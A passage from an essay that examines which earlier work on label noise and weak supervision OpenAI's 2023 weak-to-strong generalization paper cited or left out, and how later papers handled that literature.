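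Several of these works could go in more than one row, so the total is more reliable than the split. Most of the other 106 are about AI alignment, the datasets and models in the experiments, or the robustness of finetuned models.

In their related-work section, Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong learning "a special type of weakly supervised learning" and cite three papers on weak supervision. They then cite nine works from the "rich literature" on noisy labels. A tenth, by Arazo and colleagues, appears only in the appendix on the confidence loss. They also note that a weak supervisor's errors, unlike uniform noise, depend on the example.

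The oldest of the 29 works is Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 paper on entropy. Goldberg's models of clinicians, Angluin and Laird's theorem, and Dawid and Skene's work on unreliable observers are missing. A reader could still find many of the older results on label noise through Frénay and Verleysen's survey, which is on the list.

### Methods and findings

The reference list gives the pages on which each work is cited, which shows what the team used it for. Eighteen of the 29 works are cited only in the related-work section. Of the other 11, eight are cited in the description of the confidence loss, one alongside the noisy-label loss that brought no gain, and two alongside the finding that larger students copy fewer errors.

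This table shows what the team cited at the point where it reported each main result.

| 2023 result | Earlier research cited beside it |
| --- | --- |
| Students outperform their supervisors | None on imperfect labels |
| Random errors do less harm than systematic ones | None on imperfect labels |
| Students overfit to their supervisor's errors | None |
| Larger students copy fewer errors | Two papers on distillation |
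| The confidence loss helps on language tasks | Eight papers, on label noise, semi-supervised learning and related subjects |
| A chain of intermediate models helps on chess | Four texts on AI alignment |
| Unsupervised training on the task's text helps reward models | Two papers on training language models |
| Weak labels improve the student's features | One paper on misleading cues |

Of the ten works on label noise that "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" cites, eight propose methods and two are surveys. The paper cites none of them for a result about how networks respond to wrong labels, and does not mention any of them in the appendix comparing random errors with systematic ones.

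OpenAI credited earlier work on label noise only for its methods, but it credited some of the other work for its findings. It credited Stanton and colleagues, and Furlanello and colleagues, with finding that models have trouble fitting other models' predictions. In the appendix on the confidence loss, it credited Wei and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Yining Chen and colleagues with showing that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias.

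Three of those four papers share an author with the 2023 paper. Izmailov co-wrote the one by Stanton and colleagues, and Chen co-wrote both papers on self-training. With so few cases this could be chance, but a simple explanation is that the team credited the findings its members knew first-hand.

The citation of Wei and colleagues is also oddly placed. Their theorem is the closest earlier explanation of how a student can correct a systematically wrong teacher, but it appears in only one sentence of an appendix. The main text says it is "not obvious why" students should outperform their supervisors and cites no theory. The theorem was the natural place to start, although it doesn't cover naive finetuning and so would not have settled the question.

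### Nine missing works

These nine works would have been relevant to the 2023 results, and none of them is on the list:

- **Students that outperform their labels:** Guan and colleagues (2017) on medical images and digits, and Dehghani and colleagues (2017) on search.
- **Tolerance of random errors:** Rolnick and colleagues (2017).
- **Networks' capacity to fit wrong labels:** the random-label experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017), and Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) on model size.
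- **Learning true patterns before wrong labels:** Arpit and colleagues (2017), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), and Liu and colleagues (2020).
- **Learning from a weak rule:** Blum and Mitchell (1998) on co-training.

The three works on the order of learning are the most surprising omission. Burns and colleagues suggested looking for better ways to stop or regularise training, a familiar subject in research on noisy labels, but their discussion of overfitting has no citations.

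The team was also very close to this research, since it did cite the method by Arazo and colleagues, which works only because networks usually learn correct labels first.

In two other cases, the team cited a relevant work for a less relevant result. One was Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika's 2019 paper, which the team cited as evidence that pretraining helps models cope with unfamiliar data. The same paper showed that pretraining greatly reduces the harm from random label errors, which is closer to the weak-to-strong problem.

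The other case is Bain and Sammut's paper on behavioural cloning. Burns and colleagues cited it as an example of learning from human demonstrations, then wrote that such learning assumes "high-quality human supervision". But Bain and Sammut had discussed the clean-up effect, which arises because the human's actions are flawed.

### The conference version and the announcement

For the version published at the machine learning conference ICML 2024, Burns and colleagues removed ten references and added five, leaving 130. They kept all 29 works on imperfect labels and related subjects but added none of the nine missing works.

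Nine of the ten deleted references came from a paragraph on debiasing, the study of how to train models with biased data. That paragraph had described weak labels as biased in an unknown way, because the supervisor lacks ability. Its removal took out one of the paper's few links to earlier research on systematic errors. None of the five added references is a study of label noise. They include an early 2024 paper on a similar problem, learning hard tasks from easy examples, and a 2023 paper on "model collapse", the deterioration that can occur when models train on other models' output. The team raised model collapse as a possible danger for the chain of intermediate models.

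This version omits the remark that it was not obvious why students should outperform their supervisors, but does not replace it with an older explanation. The material on overfitting is now in an appendix, still without citations.

OpenAI's public announcement does not mention any earlier research on imperfect labels. In it, Burns and colleagues presented "a new research direction for superalignment", their term for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. This claim is about alignment research and doesn't rule out earlier studies of students that outperform their labels. The omission matters more than it would in most announcements because this one also invited newcomers to work on the problem, and anyone who read only the announcement would not have learned that the older field existed. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, partly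 aimed at graduate students, and said it was especially keen to fund weak-to-strong research.

### Two follow-up papers from 2024

Two theoretical papers from May 2024 dealt with the older literature very differently. This comparison covers their introductions and related-work sections.

| Older line of work | Lang and colleagues | Charikar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label noise | Discussed, mainly as a poor fit | Not discussed as a field |
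| Weak supervision | Main background | Not discussed |
| Self-training | Discussed in detail | Discussed briefly |
| Distillation | Mentioned as a contrast | Main background |
| Co-training | Discussed in detail | Only through theory on classifiers that disagree |

Lang and colleagues treated the effect as familiar. They wrote that a model trained on a language model's labels often outperforms its teacher, even when the teacher is less powerful, and cited ten papers for this, one of which was the OpenAI paper. They also showed that one of their theorems generalises Blum and Mitchell's result on co-training.

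Charikar and colleagues traced the idea of turning a weak learner into a strong one back to boosting, a 1990s technique that combines many slightly accurate classifiers into one accurate classifier. They also noted that many researchers had seen students outperform their teachers, citing papers from 2006, 2015 and 2018. In their main text, they discussed the theorem by Wei and colleagues and said that their own theorem differs in needing neither true labels nor an extra penalty during training.

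Lang and colleagues also gave a reason not to rely on the label-noise literature. They argued that the common noise models don't apply when one model labels data for another, because nothing about the errors is random. They added that even instance-dependent noise is arguably the wrong description of these errors.

This is a good reason to doubt that the old theorems apply, but a weaker one for leaving out the old experiments. The search formula that Dehghani and colleagues used also made systematic errors, and their best student models still outperformed it.

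Two papers are too few to establish a trend. Both are also theoretical and appeared within six months of OpenAI's paper, so they provide little evidence of how experimental papers, or papers from 2025 and 2026, cited the earlier work.

### Citations in the other direction

*Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, an overview chapter by Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (August 2026), does not cite the 2023 paper, though researchers on weak supervision could also have taken it up. The chapter reviews three kinds of problem. In the first, the learner knows only how much more likely one example is to be positive than another. In the second, each label names a class that the example does not belong to. In the third, each example has several candidate labels, one of which is correct.

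The missing citation is weak evidence that researchers in the two fields ignore each other's work, because none of these problems involves a weak model supervising a strong one. A recent survey of label noise would be a much better test.

The chapter shows that both fields have run into the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues complain that researchers who study candidate labels usually tune their methods on true labels, which the problem assumes are unavailable. They ask, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2023, why anyone with true labels would not train on them. In their benchmark, they treat early stopping with true labels as an upper bound on what a fair method could achieve. Burns and colleagues also treated it as an upper bound.

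Wang and colleagues also proposed ways to choose between models without true labels. One counts how often a model's answer is among the candidate labels. They proved that this picks the more accurate of two models if the wrong candidates are generated at random in certain ways, and warned that it may fail otherwise. Using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training has a similar limitation.

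### Fair credit or a gap

There is a good case that OpenAI's citations were fair. The team wanted a way to study the supervision of superhuman AI and did not claim to have discovered that students can outperform noisy labels. It named the relevant fields, cited two surveys of label noise, and noted that its confidence loss could be rewritten in the form of a 2014 method. Much of the uncited work is about random errors, which the team explicitly distinguished from its own problem.

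That defence works less well for the results that the team presented as puzzling or without context. Guan and colleagues and Dehghani and colleagues had already reported student models that outperformed the labels they were trained on. The experiments with randomly flipped labels repeated a well-known result, yet the appendix that reports them cites no research on label noise.

The omission may also have kept Burns and colleagues from testing a relevant method. Liu and colleagues' 2020 remedy for memorising wrong labels is close to the better regularisation that Burns and colleagues called for, but they did not report trying it. This remedy might not have worked on systematic errors, but it was a more obvious candidate than some of the general-purpose methods they did try.

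There is little evidence that these gaps led later researchers to rediscover old results. Lang and colleagues found the work on co-training without help from OpenAI's reference list, and EleutherAI was testing a filter from the noisy-label literature in 2024. Charikar and colleagues did prove something close to Goldberg's 1970 equation, but it was published in a psychology journal, and they probably would not have found it through a fuller list of papers on neural networks and noisy labels.

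The neighbour-based selection method that Anthropic's AI agents developed in 2026 is the best candidate for a rediscovery, because it resembles one from 2022. But it is a method, not a finding about noise, and none of the nine missing works describes it.

The missing citations probably obscured what was new in the paper more than they misled later authors. If the team had compared its overfitting results with the older studies, readers could have seen that the rise and fall in accuracy was already familiar and that the new finding was a decline within a single pass through the data.
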